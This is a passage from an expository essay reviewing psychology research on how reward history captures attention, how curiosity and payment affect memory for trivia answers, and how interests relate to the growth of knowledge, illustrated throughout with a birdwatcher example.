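Many theories of attention assume that the brain has a *priority map*, a representation of the visual scene that gives each location a weight for how likely a person is to attend to it next. Failing and Theeuwes (2017), in *Selection history*, give the example of someone looking for her bag at an airport. Her goal adds weight to anything with the bag's shape and colour. A flashing light at another carousel may draw her eye even though she isn't looking for it, because it gets its weight from its *salience*, which is how much it stands out from its surroundings.

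Psychologists used to recognise only these two influences, so they divided attention into voluntary attention, which follows goals, and involuntary attention, which follows salience. In 2012, Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes argued that this division is incomplete, because people often attend to things that neither stand out nor help with what they are doing. They proposed a third influence, *selection history*, the lasting effect of what a person has attended to before. According to Anderson (2021), this history includes objects that came with a reward or with something unpleasant, and objects that the person has looked for many times.

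The table uses invented weights to show how the three influences might add up for a woman looking for a diamond among circles. One of the circles is red, a colour that used to earn her money.

| Object | Current goal | Salience | Past experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond (the target) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Red circle | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Any other circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The red circle scores 7 and the diamond scores 6, although the circle is useless to her and stands out less. If she concentrated harder, so that her goal added 6 instead of 4, the diamond would score higher, by 8 to 7. Salience affects the map almost immediately, while goals take longer, so a hasty glance is more likely to go to the wrong place.

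Distraction by salient objects is compatible with the goal-slot picture, since a flashing light can distract people whatever their goal is. Distraction by a once-rewarded colour is harder to reconcile with it, because the colour draws attention as a result of something the person was pursuing earlier.

### Colours that used to pay

Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, trained 26 people on 1,008 rounds of a search task. Each round showed several coloured circles, exactly one of which was red or green. Participants reported whether the line inside that circle was vertical or horizontal. For half of them, a correct answer usually earned 5 cents if the circle was red and 1 cent if it was green. For the other half, green paid more. Nobody told participants about this difference, so they had to learn it from experience.

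The participants then did 480 unpaid rounds of a different search. The target was the one shape that differed from the rest, and the experimenters told them to ignore colour. The target was never red or green, but in half of the rounds one of the other shapes was.

Participants took an average of 665 milliseconds to respond when no shape had an old target colour, 673 when one had the low-paying colour and 681 when one had the high-paying colour. The high-paying colour therefore delayed them by 16 milliseconds, but neither colour led to more mistakes. Eight other people, who did only the unpaid search, showed no such delay, so it was not due to the old target colours, red and green, being more eye-catching than the others.

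This effect is called *value-driven attentional capture*. Anderson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 new people, who had only 240 rounds of training but earned twice as much per answer. The high-paying colour slowed them by 15 milliseconds. When 19 of them returned between 4 and 21 days later and did the unpaid search again, the colour still slowed them by 16 milliseconds. Reviewers report that the effect can last much longer, but they give different figures. Failing and Theeuwes say up to six months, while Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026), in *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, say over a year.

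People who could hold less visual information in mind were more distracted (r = −0.47 in both experiments). They were no slower in rounds without an old target colour, so general slowness does not explain the difference. This suggests that the same past rewards interfere more with some people's goals than with others'.

In a later experiment, reported in *Reward predictions bias attentional selection*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2013) paid people during the second search. This matters because a defender of the goal-slot picture could argue that the earlier participants had little reason to resist distraction, since they earned nothing in that search. The 16 participants in the later experiment usually earned 3 cents for finding one target shape and 1 cent for the other. The old colours still slowed them by 22 to 25 milliseconds, and slowed them more when the shape they were looking for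 had recently paid well. Under the expected value of control model, we would expect the opposite, because people had more reason to concentrate when they could earn more. But the sample was small and the sums were tiny, so a very large payment might still help.

### Looking at the distractor and losing the reward

In other experiments, people lose money by looking at the wrong object. In *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024) tracked students' eyes as the students tried to look at a grey diamond as quickly as possible. One of the circles around the diamond was blue or orange, and its colour showed what the student could win. Blue might mean a lemon worth 500 points, and orange a banana worth 10. The points were later converted into money. A student who looked at the coloured circle before the diamond lost the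 fruit.

The experimenters explained this rule at the start, but the students looked at the coloured circles anyway. They looked more often at the colour that signalled 500 points, even though each glance at it lost them fifty times as many points. The bias was strongest in their fastest eye movements. According to Garre-Frutos and colleagues, people in similar experiments kept looking even when they fully understood the rule and were trying not to.

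It is harder to argue that these students weren't trying, because they wanted the points and lost them by looking. But the colour signalled the reward they were currently pursuing, not one from an earlier task. They may have mistaken a sign of the reward for a way of getting it. They may also have wanted to know how much was at stake. Curiosity can't be the whole explanation, though, because in some earlier experiments the bias lasted for a while after people learned there was nothing more to win. In *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention* (2016), however, the distractors stopped capturing attention in blocks without reward.

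Failing and Theeuwes describe another experiment in which attention worked against people's interests. Participants searched for a shape of one colour while ignoring a shape of another. The experimenters told them that the two colours would swap after every high reward, but participants' attention was still drawn to the colour that had just been highly rewarded, which now belonged to the distractor.

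### Reward or practice

People paid to find red circles also get a lot of practice at it, and practice alone might explain why red distracts them later. Anderson and colleagues tested this by giving ten people the long training for a flat fee of $25, with no reward after each answer. The old target colours then had no detectable effect. But ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and several later studies found that old targets could distract people who had never been rewarded for finding them.

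Munneke, Corbett and van der Burg (2020), in *Learned prioritization yields attentional biases through selection history*, suggest that these biases come from the habit of putting one colour ahead of another. In their first experiment, 32 people learned rules that worked like rock, paper, scissors. If red and green appeared together, the target was in the red shape. Green took priority over blue, and blue over red. No colour was more important overall, and none had a lasting advantage. In their second experiment, the colours had a fixed ranking. People earned no money for following it, but they were later slower when a distractor had the top-ranked colour than when it had a lower-ranked one. Participants in the paid experiments may similarly have got into the habit of looking for the better-paid colour first.

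Reward and practice both seem to contribute to how distracting an object later becomes. *Value-based attention capture* (2020) used three target colours in training, one linked to gains, one to losses and one to neither. The colour linked to gains later distracted people most, but the colour linked to neither also distracted them. This doesn't completely separate the two explanations, since people may have searched harder for the colour linked to gains during training.

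The best evidence for an effect of reward comes from colours that people never had to find. The coloured circle in the fruit experiment was never the target, so the students had no practice at selecting it. In *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* (2016), colours that signalled reward appeared only in the centre of the screen, where people were already looking, so people got no practice at moving their attention to them. Those colours still distracted people later.

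*Reward-Driven Distraction* (Rusz, Le Pelley and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of many such experiments. In 55 of the results, people had earned the reward by responding to the object that later distracted them, and in 36 the object had only signalled a reward. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. The comparison is rough because laboratories that preferred different methods also tended to use different tasks.

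A colour that signals a reward does not always become distracting. Garre-Frutos and colleagues had 153 people search for a diamond while a coloured circle showed whether their points would be multiplied by ten. Occasionally, half had to report the circle's colour and the other half had to report which side of the screen it had been on. In the group that reported colours, the high-reward colour slowed people by 10 milliseconds more than the low-reward one. In the other group the difference was only 1 millisecond, which could easily be due to chance. People who had worked out what the colours meant were also more distracted by them. Similarly, *Don't let it distract you* (2017) found that the capture of attention by a colour that only signalled reward depended on whether people knew about the link. So a person's goals while learning, which affect what she attends to, also affect what can distract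 her later.

It is less clear that people have to care about the reward. *Distraction driven by reward history* (2026) compared money with rewards for environmental sustainability, which matter much more to some people than to others. The experiments measured how the distractor in one round affected capture in the next. Both kinds of reward gave the same pattern, and people's attitudes to the environment made no detectable difference. If capture closely followed people's values, keen environmentalists should have responded differently from everyone else. Perhaps a signal of success is enough to produce this pattern, whatever the reward is.

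### From one task to another

A bias that appeared only in the original task would have little effect on a person who moved on to a new goal. In an early experiment, Della Libera and Chelazzi found that shapes that had brought high rewards interfered only if the training and test tasks were identical. But most later evidence suggests that capture can carry over to a new task. The supplement to *Reward-Driven Distraction* compares 23 results from experiments that changed the task after training with 37 from experiments that kept it the same, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them.

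It can also spread to things people have never seen. In experiments that Failing and Theeuwes describe, participants watched a rapid stream of pictures of one kind of scenery, such as fields, and had to spot a picture of another kind, such as a forest. They did worse when the stream included a kind of scenery that had brought them a reward in earlier training, such as mountains. New pictures of mountains had the same effect as the ones from training. In the same way, ten years of looking for warblers might have given the birdwatcher a bias towards anything that looks like a warbler.

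Meyer, Hopfinger and colleagues (2024), in *From learned value to sustained bias*, scanned the brains of 27 adults during both training and a different test. In training, finding a circle of one colour usually earned 30 cents, and finding a circle of another colour earned nothing. In the test, two coloured circles appeared with a letter in each, and people had to report whether an S or a P was present. The colours did not predict which circle held that letter.

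The researchers scored performance as response time divided by accuracy, so lower scores are better. People scored 541 when the letter was in the circle with the once-rewarded colour, 556 when neither circle had an old target colour, and 579 when the once-rewarded colour was in the other circle. The unpaid target colour had no such effect. Past reward therefore directed people's attention whether that helped or hurt their performance.

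The scans support the theory that dopamine released in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, strengthens the way visual areas represent a rewarded object. Those areas would then send a stronger signal to parts of the parietal cortex that are thought to hold the priority map. In people whose striatum had responded more to the rewarded colour during training, that colour later produced more activity in visual and parietal areas than neutral colours did. These people also found it harder to move their attention away from it (ρ = 0.47).

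However, Meyer and colleagues did not measure dopamine, and their results are correlations in a small sample. The striatal response also did not predict any extra visual or parietal activity when they compared the previously rewarded colour directly with the unrewarded target colour. Some of the change may therefore come from having searched for the colour rather than from the reward.

### When the reward changes value

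If attention depends on what a person wants now, an object should attract less attention once the reward it signals becomes worthless. Earlier researchers tested this by linking pictures to a chocolate smell or a drink and then letting people eat or drink until they wanted no more. Some found that the pictures attracted less attention afterwards, but others found no change. Looking at the pictures did people no harm, so they may have chosen to keep doing it.

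Le and colleagues used their fruit task to avoid this problem. After 384 rounds, they told 51 students that the 500-point fruit was now worth only 10 points, the same as the other fruit. Every student correctly reported the new values. They still looked more often at the colour that had signalled 500 points, and this bias showed little sign of fading over the next 192 rounds. Another 55 students learned that both fruits were now worth 500 points, and their bias also persisted. It made no difference whether students could see which fruit they were winning.

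In a further experiment, the fruits swapped values. Telling people about the swap was not enough to overcome the old bias. But people who also saw which fruit they won in each round began to favour the colour that now signalled the larger reward.

Le and colleagues suggest that changing what they attend to takes people effort, and that they make this effort only if one reward is worth more than the other. This fits the idea that people exert control when it seems worthwhile. But the students whose fruits had equal values also had a reason to change, since every glance at either colour still lost them a fruit.

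The students updated their beliefs about the fruits as soon as they read the new values, but their attention changed only with further experience, and sometimes not even then. The goal-slot picture describes their beliefs well but not their attention. Still, the results of the swap suggest that attention can be redirected, but slowly.

### How much a glance costs

Across the studies that Rusz and colleagues combined, the average standardised effect was 0.35, meaning that the average amount of distraction was about a third of its standard deviation across people. If the scores were normally distributed, the high-reward object would distract about 64% of people more than the low-reward one, while the other 36% would show the reverse, partly because of measurement error. The average mostly describes visual search, which produced 59 of the 91 results and where effects tend to be larger than in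 some other tasks.

The effect looks even smaller in milliseconds. Garre-Frutos and colleagues combined their results with those of earlier experiments that used almost the same task. High-reward colours caused an extra delay of about 12 milliseconds if people knew what the colours meant or had to attend to them, and about 2 milliseconds otherwise.

The 16-millisecond delay in the original experiment added 2.4% to people's response times, so past reward did affect their present work, but it reduced their competence only slightly. If the birdwatcher spent an hour on similar searches and each took 2.4% longer, she would finish less than a minute and a half late. She probably wouldn't make more mistakes either.

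The same glance can do much more harm when there is no chance to look again. People watching a rapid stream of pictures missed some of their targets, and the students in the fruit experiment lost the whole reward. A driver who looks at the wrong thing for a moment could also be in danger. The birdwatcher reading shipping records, however, can go back to a line she has skipped.

Researchers know less about whether such distractions interfere with difficult thinking. In *Reward-associated distractors can harm cognitive performance*, Rusz, Bijleveld and Kompier (2018) showed people once-rewarded cues during a maths task in two experiments, with mixed results. *Do Reward-Related Distractors Impair Cognitive Performance? Perhaps Not* (2019), by the same researchers, suggests that these distractors may not harm performance. In *Disruptions of Sustained Spatial Attention Can Be Resistant to the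 Distractor’s Prior Reward Associations* (2021), 21 people had to keep their attention on one place, and distractors did not detectably reduce their accuracy.

A glance at *Blackcap*, then, would probably delay the birdwatcher by a fraction of a second. She would lose far more time if the name set her thinking about warblers for ten minutes, but experiments in which each round lasts a second or two can't measure that.

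## Memory experiments on curiosity

Even if the birdwatcher spent an hour undistracted on the shipping records, she might remember less the next morning than she would after an hour with warbler records. This would be partly because she already knows so much about warblers. But she also wants to know about them, and that may help her remember what she reads. Psychologists usually test this with trivia questions, because the same person will be curious about some answers and indifferent to others.

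### The trivia design

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, gave students at the California Institute of Technology 40 trivia questions. The students guessed each answer, rated their curiosity about it from 1 to 7, and said how likely their guess was to be right. Each question then appeared again, followed by the answer. Sixteen students did this without knowing about the memory test, and 12 of them came back 11 to 16 days later to recall the answers for 25 cents an answer.

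Kang and colleagues looked only at questions that the students had first got wrong. Students remembered more answers to the third of these questions that made them most curious than to the third that made them least curious. The difference was large (1.11 standard deviations), but the estimate is rough because there were only 12 people. The ratings seemed to measure a real desire to know. In another experiment, 30 students had to give up a token or wait to see an answer, and they were more willing to do so when they were more curious.

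Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014), in *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit*, added faces that had nothing to do with the trivia questions. Participants first rated questions until each person had 56 they were curious about and 56 they weren't, leaving out any they were sure they could answer. They then saw these questions again in a brain scanner, each followed by a 14-second wait and the answer. Halfway through the wait, a stranger's face appeared, and participants judged whether that person was likely to know the answer.

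The 19 people in the scanner took a surprise test about an hour later. They recalled 71% of the answers they had been curious about and 54% of the others. Another 28 people, who took the test a day later, recalled 46% and 28%.

Other researchers have also found that people remember answers better when they are curious about them. In *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation* (2022), 23 people recalled 63% of the answers they were curious about and 40% of the others. *Curiosity Killed the Cat but Not Memory* (Padulo, Marascia and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect in younger and older adults. *Integrating lines of research on children's curiosity-driven learning* (van Schijndel and Jansen, 2025) reported it in 32 children aged 10 to 12.

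### Dopamine and the hippocampus

Gruber and colleagues think curiosity improves memory partly through dopamine. When people saw a question that made them curious, activity rose in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine-producing cells and in the nucleus accumbens, which responds to expected rewards. It did not rise when they saw the answer. More activity in the nucleus accumbens and the right hippocampus when people saw the question also went with better recall of the answer later, but only for answers they were curious about.

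In the proposed mechanism, the hippocampus stores a new memory by strengthening connections between neurons. For the change to last, the neurons have to make new proteins, and dopamine stimulates them to do so. If curiosity releases dopamine in the hippocampus while a person waits for an answer, the dopamine should help preserve whatever she takes in around that time, including a stranger's face.

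Much of the evidence for these steps comes from rodents, and the scans did not measure dopamine. Attention could also explain why people remember the answers better. Gruber and Ranganath's (2019) review, *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory*, describes an experiment in which curious people looked in advance at where the answer would appear. The students in Kang's study had wider pupils just before answers they were curious about, which may be a sign of alertness.

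Gruber and colleagues replied that attention can't be the whole explanation. If curiosity only made people concentrate on the question, they should remember an irrelevant face less well, yet they remembered it better. Their case for dopamine therefore relies quite heavily on the result for faces.

### Whether curiosity helps with unrelated material

The effect on faces was small from the start. Gruber and colleagues scored people by the share of old faces they recognised minus the share of new faces they wrongly said they had seen. The scores were 42.4% for faces shown while people were curious and 38.2% for the others. This difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.032), but the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. A day later, the scores were 39.6% and 38.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For faces that people recognised with confidence,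 the difference was still four percentage points.

Later results are mixed. Padulo and colleagues found the effect in both of their age groups. *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory* (Murphy, Dehmelt and colleagues, 2021) found it in two experiments, but only for faces that appeared soon after the question. According to van Schijndel and Jansen, *States of curiosity and interest enhance memory differently* reported that children and adolescents remembered the answers better when they were curious, but not the unrelated material.

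Sobczak, Steiger and colleagues closely followed Gruber's design with young and older adults in *Curiosity and surprise differentially affect memory depending on age* (2025). Their second experiment had usable face data from 66 people. Its results were about four times as likely if curiosity had no effect on memory for faces as if it had one. The researchers describe the evidence for such effects as weak and inconsistent.

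*States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts* (Keller, Salvi and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect with more complicated material. The researchers, who included Gruber, replaced the faces with facts from science, history and English, and tested 239 people on them straight afterwards. People did about four or five percentage points worse on facts that came with trivia questions they were curious about. This happened whether the fact appeared before or after the answer.

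Keller and colleagues suggest that a fact competes with a trivia question for the same mental processes, whereas a face does not. The timing of the test may also matter, because a memory benefit that depends on making proteins could take time to appear. But if curiosity can make people remember nearby facts less well, attention is a more plausible explanation than Gruber and colleagues allowed, and showing the birdwatcher a puzzle about warblers between pages of shipping records would be a poor way to help her remember the records.

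### Paying people to learn

A defender of the goal-slot picture might expect payment to make up for a lack of curiosity. Murayama and Kuhbandner (2011), in *Money enhances memory consolidation*, tested this with 45 students and 44 trivia questions that hardly anyone could answer. Half of the students earned 25 euro cents for each correct guess. Everyone saw the correct answers, and nobody knew there would be memory tests ten minutes and a week later.

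After ten minutes, the paid group recalled 82% of the answers and the unpaid group 78%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After a week, the figures were 53% and 42%. Nearly all of the benefit of payment came from questions that another 20 people had rated as dull.

| Recall after a week | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Dull questions | 25% | 45% |
| Interesting questions | 55% | 59% |

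Payment reduced the gap between interesting and dull questions from 30 percentage points to 14. The interesting questions might have left less room for improvement, so Murayama and Kuhbandner also looked at a set of interesting questions whose answers were hard to remember. Unpaid students recalled 24% of these answers and paid students 27%. One explanation they offer is that payment helps the brain store answers but also makes an interesting task less interesting, so the two effects cancel out.

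This experiment doesn't show how well the students could have remembered the dull answers if they had tried. They were paid small sums for guessing and nothing for remembering. Other people also rated how interesting the questions were, so some students may have been fascinated by questions rated as dull.

Later studies have had mixed results on whether payment improves memory only for dull material. In *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli*, Meliss, Tsuchiyagaito and colleagues (2024) cite one study that replicated this pattern in younger and older adults and two that did not find it. Meliss and colleagues, who included Murayama, did not find it either. In three experiments with 205 people, participants watched videos of magic tricks and rated their curiosity. Half could earn a bonus for estimating how many people could work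 out each trick. A week later, both curiosity and the bonus had improved participants' confident recognition of what happened in the tricks, and the bonus helped about as much with tricks that had made them curious as with the others.

It isn't clear whether money and curiosity improve memory through the same brain processes. Earlier brain scans had linked memory for rewarded material to the same midbrain regions and hippocampus. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* (2026) cites evidence that curiosity and hunger both activate the nucleus accumbens when people decide whether to satisfy them. Money may also help people remember things unrelated to it. In *Consolidation power of extrinsic rewards* (2013), a sign that a reward was available improved people's later memory for irrelevant things they had seen just before it.

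But the effects of curiosity and payment differ in some ways. Curiosity improved memory in Gruber's participants within about an hour, while payment made little difference in Murayama and Kuhbandner's test after ten minutes. In the magic experiments, curiosity had a larger benefit for memories people were more confident about, but the bonus did not show this trend. Meliss and colleagues also did not find that curiosity itself affected activity in the reward regions they examined, though it was linked to areas of the cortex involved in attention and uncertainty. Dopamine may therefore explain only part of what curiosity does.

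### Being curious about what one half knows

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers measured people's curiosity rather than assigning it, so it is hard to tell what causes the better memory. If the birdwatcher has the name of a warbler on the tip of her tongue, she will probably be curious to hear it, but she would also find it easy to remember even if she weren't curious. Gruber and colleagues left out only the questions that people were sure they could answer, so some of the remaining questions may have been half familiar.

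Kang's results show how closely curiosity depends on what people think they know. If P is the probability that a student gave to her own guess, the curve that best fitted her curiosity was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

A student's curiosity was 0.49 standard deviations below her own average when she was sure her guess was wrong, 0.88 below when she was sure it was right, and 0.51 above when she gave it an even chance (P = 0.5). When Kang and colleagues controlled for P and P(1 − P), curious students still remembered more. The effect also remained in the 2022 scanning study and in van Schijndel and Jansen's study of children, after controlling for how likely people thought they were to know the answer.

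But people can misjudge how much they know. Wade and Kidd (2019), in *The role of prior knowledge and curiosity in learning*, asked 87 people to guess the answers to 100 questions and say how close they thought each guess was. Three assistants then judged how close the guesses were. When people knew they had got a question wrong, their curiosity correlated with how close they thought they were (r = 0.23) but hardly with how close they actually were (r = 0.09).

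Curiosity and actual closeness each predicted what people remembered later, and by about the same amount. Wade and Kidd write that a one-standard-deviation increase in curiosity raised the probability of a correct answer by 56%, but they seem to have misread their model. Its coefficient of 0.26 implies that the odds rose by about 30%. For a typical person and question, that would raise the probability from about 72% to 77%, which fits their description of the benefit as small.

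The magic tricks avoid some of the difficulty because people don't need particular knowledge to be curious about them. But the participants rated their curiosity after seeing each trick, and a more surprising trick may be easier to remember for reasons other than curiosity.

A better test would raise curiosity in a randomly chosen group of people. This is possible in principle, since Schutte and Malouff (2022), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the impact of curiosity-enhancing interventions*, combined 41 randomised trials and found that the interventions raised curiosity by an average of 0.57 standard deviations. It is harder to raise curiosity without changing anything else that affects memory. *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning* (2019) reports that people become more curious about an answer if they first predict it, but making a prediction might help them remember the answer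 even if it didn't make them more curious.

Chen, Whatley and colleagues (2025), in *Does repetition enhance curiosity to learn trivia question answers?*, changed people's curiosity without giving them more information about the answers. They showed some questions once and others several times. People were more curious about the questions they had seen once, but if they had to guess the answers first, they were more curious about the repeated ones. Repetition also makes a question more familiar, so a difference in memory between the two kinds of question might not come from curiosity.

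### Equal time, unequal memory

Curious people might also remember more because they study for longer. *Motivation to Learn* (2019) tested this with people who knew they were supposed to learn the answers. In one experiment, everyone had the same fixed time for each answer, and a week later they remembered more of the answers they had been curious about. In the other, they could take as long as they liked and spent longer on answers they were curious about, but the extra time didn't account for the better memory.

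Some of these people could also earn a reward for each answer they recalled, and curiosity still helped them. This matches the birdwatcher's situation more closely than Murayama and Kuhbandner's experiment does, because people had a reason to remember the dull answers too. A much larger reward might have led them to rehearse the dull answers until they recalled them as well as the interesting ones.

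These experiments compared each person with herself, so differences in general ability can't explain why she remembered some answers better than others. Extending the result to a comparison between two people takes a further, fairly small inference. If two equally able people have to learn the same facts in the same time, and both sincerely try, the one who wants to know the facts will probably remember more. On the goal-slot picture, they should do equally well, because they have the same goal and the same ability to pursue it. The size of the difference is uncertain, because nobody has fully separated the effect of wanting to know something from the effect of already half knowing it.

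## Long-term studies of interests and the growth of knowledge

A birdwatcher who is free to choose will spend far more evenings studying birds than shipping. After ten years, she could know a great deal about birds and almost nothing about shipping, even if she started with equal talent for both. A week-long experiment can't show knowledge building up this way, so psychologists follow people for longer or compare what different adults know.

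### Investing a general ability in particular subjects

In 1943, the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two parts. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve new problems where earlier learning is little help. In a typical test, a person sees a pattern of shapes with one missing and picks the shape that completes it. *Crystallized knowledge*, which psychologists usually call crystallized intelligence, is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired. Tests of it mostly consist of factual questions.

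Cattell's *investment theory* connects the two by treating a person's knowledge as the result of years of using fluid intelligence to learn (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024, *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*). Interest, time and memory help to determine how much people learn, and about what. This is fairly close to the goal-slot picture, since a person could use the same fluid intelligence to learn about birds or ships. But each year of learning leaves the person better equipped for some subjects than for others.

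Cattell left open whether the effects of ability and interest on learning add together or multiply. If they add, a given rise in interest increases learning by the same amount for everyone, whereas if they multiply, it increases learning more for people with higher ability. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* reports that about half of the studies testing this found that ability and interest strengthen each other's effects, while the rest found no such pattern or the opposite one.

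Phillip Ackerman extended Cattell's theory to explain what adults know. His theory is called PPIK, for intelligence-as-process (roughly fluid intelligence), personality, interests and intelligence-as-knowledge. Ackerman added a few traits that influence what people learn, mainly openness to experience (a liking for new ideas and experiences) and vocational interests, such as artistic or investigative ones. He also proposed that ability and knowledge in turn increase investigative interests. The theory predicts that equally able adults will know different things if their interests differ.

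Matthias Ziegler and his colleagues later proposed the openness-fluid-crystallized-intelligence (OFCI) model. According to *The Enriching Interplay between Openness and Interest*, the model holds that open people seek out more stimulating surroundings, which exercise and so raise their fluid intelligence. People with higher fluid intelligence succeed more often at new challenges, which makes them more open. Openness increases knowledge only indirectly, because people need fluid intelligence to make sense of a new experience before they can learn from it.

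Ziegler's OFCI model is harder to reconcile with the goal-slot picture than the other two theories, because in it what people like doing affects their general ability as well as what they apply it to. In Cattell's theory, interests affect only what people apply the ability to.

### How closely interests and knowledge go together

In 2013, Sophie von Stumm and Ackerman combined studies of 34 traits that affect how people invest their time and effort in learning. *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* reports that they found an average correlation of 0.30 between these traits and cognitive abilities. At that correlation, people one standard deviation above average on a trait would tend to score 0.30 standard deviations above average on ability tests, and the trait would account for about 9% of the variation in scores.

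Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, combined results for need for cognition and a closely related trait, typical intellectual engagement, which covers slightly broader habits such as reading. Together the two traits correlated 0.26 with crystallized knowledge and 0.18 with fluid intelligence. Intellectual engagement alone correlated 0.35 with knowledge. These results fit investment theory, which predicts a stronger link with knowledge than with fluid intelligence. But people who enjoy thinking may also try harder on the tests, which would raise their scores even if they hadn't learned more.

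General tests may also miss much of what an interest teaches. A birdwatcher who knows many migration routes might get only one extra question right in a general knowledge quiz. Ackerman therefore tested adults' knowledge field by field. In a sample of 228 educated people aged 21 to 62, the middle-aged knew more than the young in many fields, and what people knew was related to their abilities, personalities and interests. On traditional tests, intelligence seems to peak at around 25, but APS's *Intelligence Redefined* reports Ackerman's argument that psychologists should give adults credit for knowledge they gained after school.

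Ackerman tested people of different ages once, instead of following the same people as they aged. The middle-aged participants may have had different schooling from the young ones. His results also can't show whether people learned about a field because it interested them or became interested as they learned.

### Looking for which comes first

Laine, Veermans and colleagues, in *Individual interest and learning in secondary school STEM education*, list three possibilities: interest leads to learning, learning leads to interest, or the two develop together. To choose between these possibilities, researchers measure interest and knowledge at least twice and check whether early interest predicts later gains in knowledge.

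The results have been disappointing for investment theory. Scherrer and colleagues found eight earlier studies that had followed young people's fluid intelligence, knowledge and at least one investment trait, such as interest, over time. Seven samples came from Germany and one from China. In most of these studies, fluid intelligence predicted gains in knowledge, but investment traits usually didn't.

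Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 pupils in academically selective German schools at the start and end of a school year. The pupils answered 64 factual questions from 16 areas, solved shape puzzles that measured fluid intelligence, and said how much they enjoyed thinking. Neither fluid intelligence nor enjoyment of thinking, nor the two combined, significantly predicted how much knowledge the pupils gained.

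Enjoyment of thinking, or need for cognition, predicted gains in fluid intelligence, as expected under the OFCI model. The average pupil gained 4.1 points on the researchers' scale, and a pupil one standard deviation higher in need for cognition gained roughly 1.1 points more. Higher fluid intelligence also predicted a growing enjoyment of thinking. However, most earlier studies had not found that investment traits such as need for cognition raise fluid intelligence, and pupils who like thinking may simply have put more effort into the second test.

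One school year may be too short to test a theory about how knowledge grows over decades. The pupils' ranking on the knowledge test hardly changed during the year (the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92), so there was little change to explain. The researchers also measured academic interests but left them out of this analysis, because an interest in a single subject should mainly predict knowledge of that subject, which is the more relevant comparison for the birdwatcher.

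In a pooled analysis of 29 studies that followed about 73,000 schoolchildren, earlier achievement predicted later motivation about twice as strongly as earlier motivation predicted later achievement (standardised coefficients of 0.18 and 0.10). Motivation's effect on later achievement came from children's confidence in their own abilities. Interest, enjoyment and other kinds of motivation didn't predict later achievement (average coefficient −0.002).

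This seems to favour the view that learning leads to interest. But schools decide what children study and for how long, so interested children have little chance to spend more time on a subject, which is the main way interest ought to increase knowledge. University students have more choice, and *Does interest fit between student and study program*, which combined 23 studies, reports that students do slightly better on courses that match their interests.

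Interests may grow out of a more general enjoyment of thinking. *Need for Cognition Predicts Academic Interest Development* (2025) reports that among 922 secondary school pupils tested four times, enjoyment of thinking predicted later interest in school subjects, but interest didn't predict later enjoyment of thinking.

### How a third factor can look like an effect of interest

Even if early interest had predicted later knowledge, that wouldn't prove that interest was the cause. Suppose a home full of books makes children both more interested in nature and more knowledgeable about it, while interest and knowledge have no effect on each other. Let H be the effect of the home, and let each e be an independent random fluctuation that varies as much as H does:

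early interest = H + e₁

early knowledge = H + e₂

later knowledge = H + e₃

If all the scores are measured from the average, the best prediction of later knowledge from the two early scores is

predicted later knowledge = ⅓ × early knowledge + ⅓ × early interest

In this example, interest has no effect on learning. It improves the prediction only because it gives more information about the child's home. A researcher would still find that interested children learned more than equally knowledgeable children who were less interested. Early knowledge would predict later interest for the same reason, and the researcher might conclude that each causes the other. A child's ability, school or early success could mislead researchers in the same way.

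One solution is to compare each child with herself. Paschke, Steinmayr and colleagues (2025), in *Re‐Examination of the Reciprocal Relation Between Intrinsic Motivation and Competence Beliefs*, used a model that separates a child's usual level from her ups and downs. It tests whether a child who is keener than usual on one occasion does better than usual on the next. In the example above, this would remove H and, with it, the false effect. Paschke and colleagues applied the model to how much German primary school pupils enjoyed maths and how good they thought they were at it. In samples of 670 and 542 children, they found little or no evidence that either affected the other.

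This method has a drawback for studying lifelong interests. If a girl's love of birds has stayed the same since she was five, the model includes everything she has learned because of it in her usual level of knowledge. The model also can't remove outside influences that change over time, such as a new teacher.

Studies of schooling have better designs. Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so a simple correlation can't show that education makes people cleverer. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) combined 142 estimates from studies designed to account for this. Some used legal changes that made whole year groups stay at school longer. Others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are nearly the same age but have had different amounts of teaching. An extra year of education raised intelligence scores by roughly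 one to five points.

Researchers could study interests in a similar way. If a birdwatching club for ten-year-olds had more applicants than places, it could draw lots, and researchers could test winners and losers on birds, shipping and fluid intelligence every year until they were 20. The club would also teach the children about birds directly, so a third group would get as many hours of ordinary lessons about birds. If the club members learned more than this group after the club and the lessons ended, interest would be the likely reason. The shipping test would show whether they learned more in general or only about birds.

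### Low IQs and complex bets

Two well-known studies examine how much knowledge matters compared with general ability, but not where that knowledge comes from. In *A Day at the Races* (1986), Ceci and Liker studied 30 regular racegoers and classed 14 of them as experts at working out the odds. The racegoers judged the chances of horses in real races and in 50 invented ones. The experts considered many facts about each horse and let the importance of one fact depend on others. For example, someone might give a fast time more weight if the horse had run it against strong opponents.

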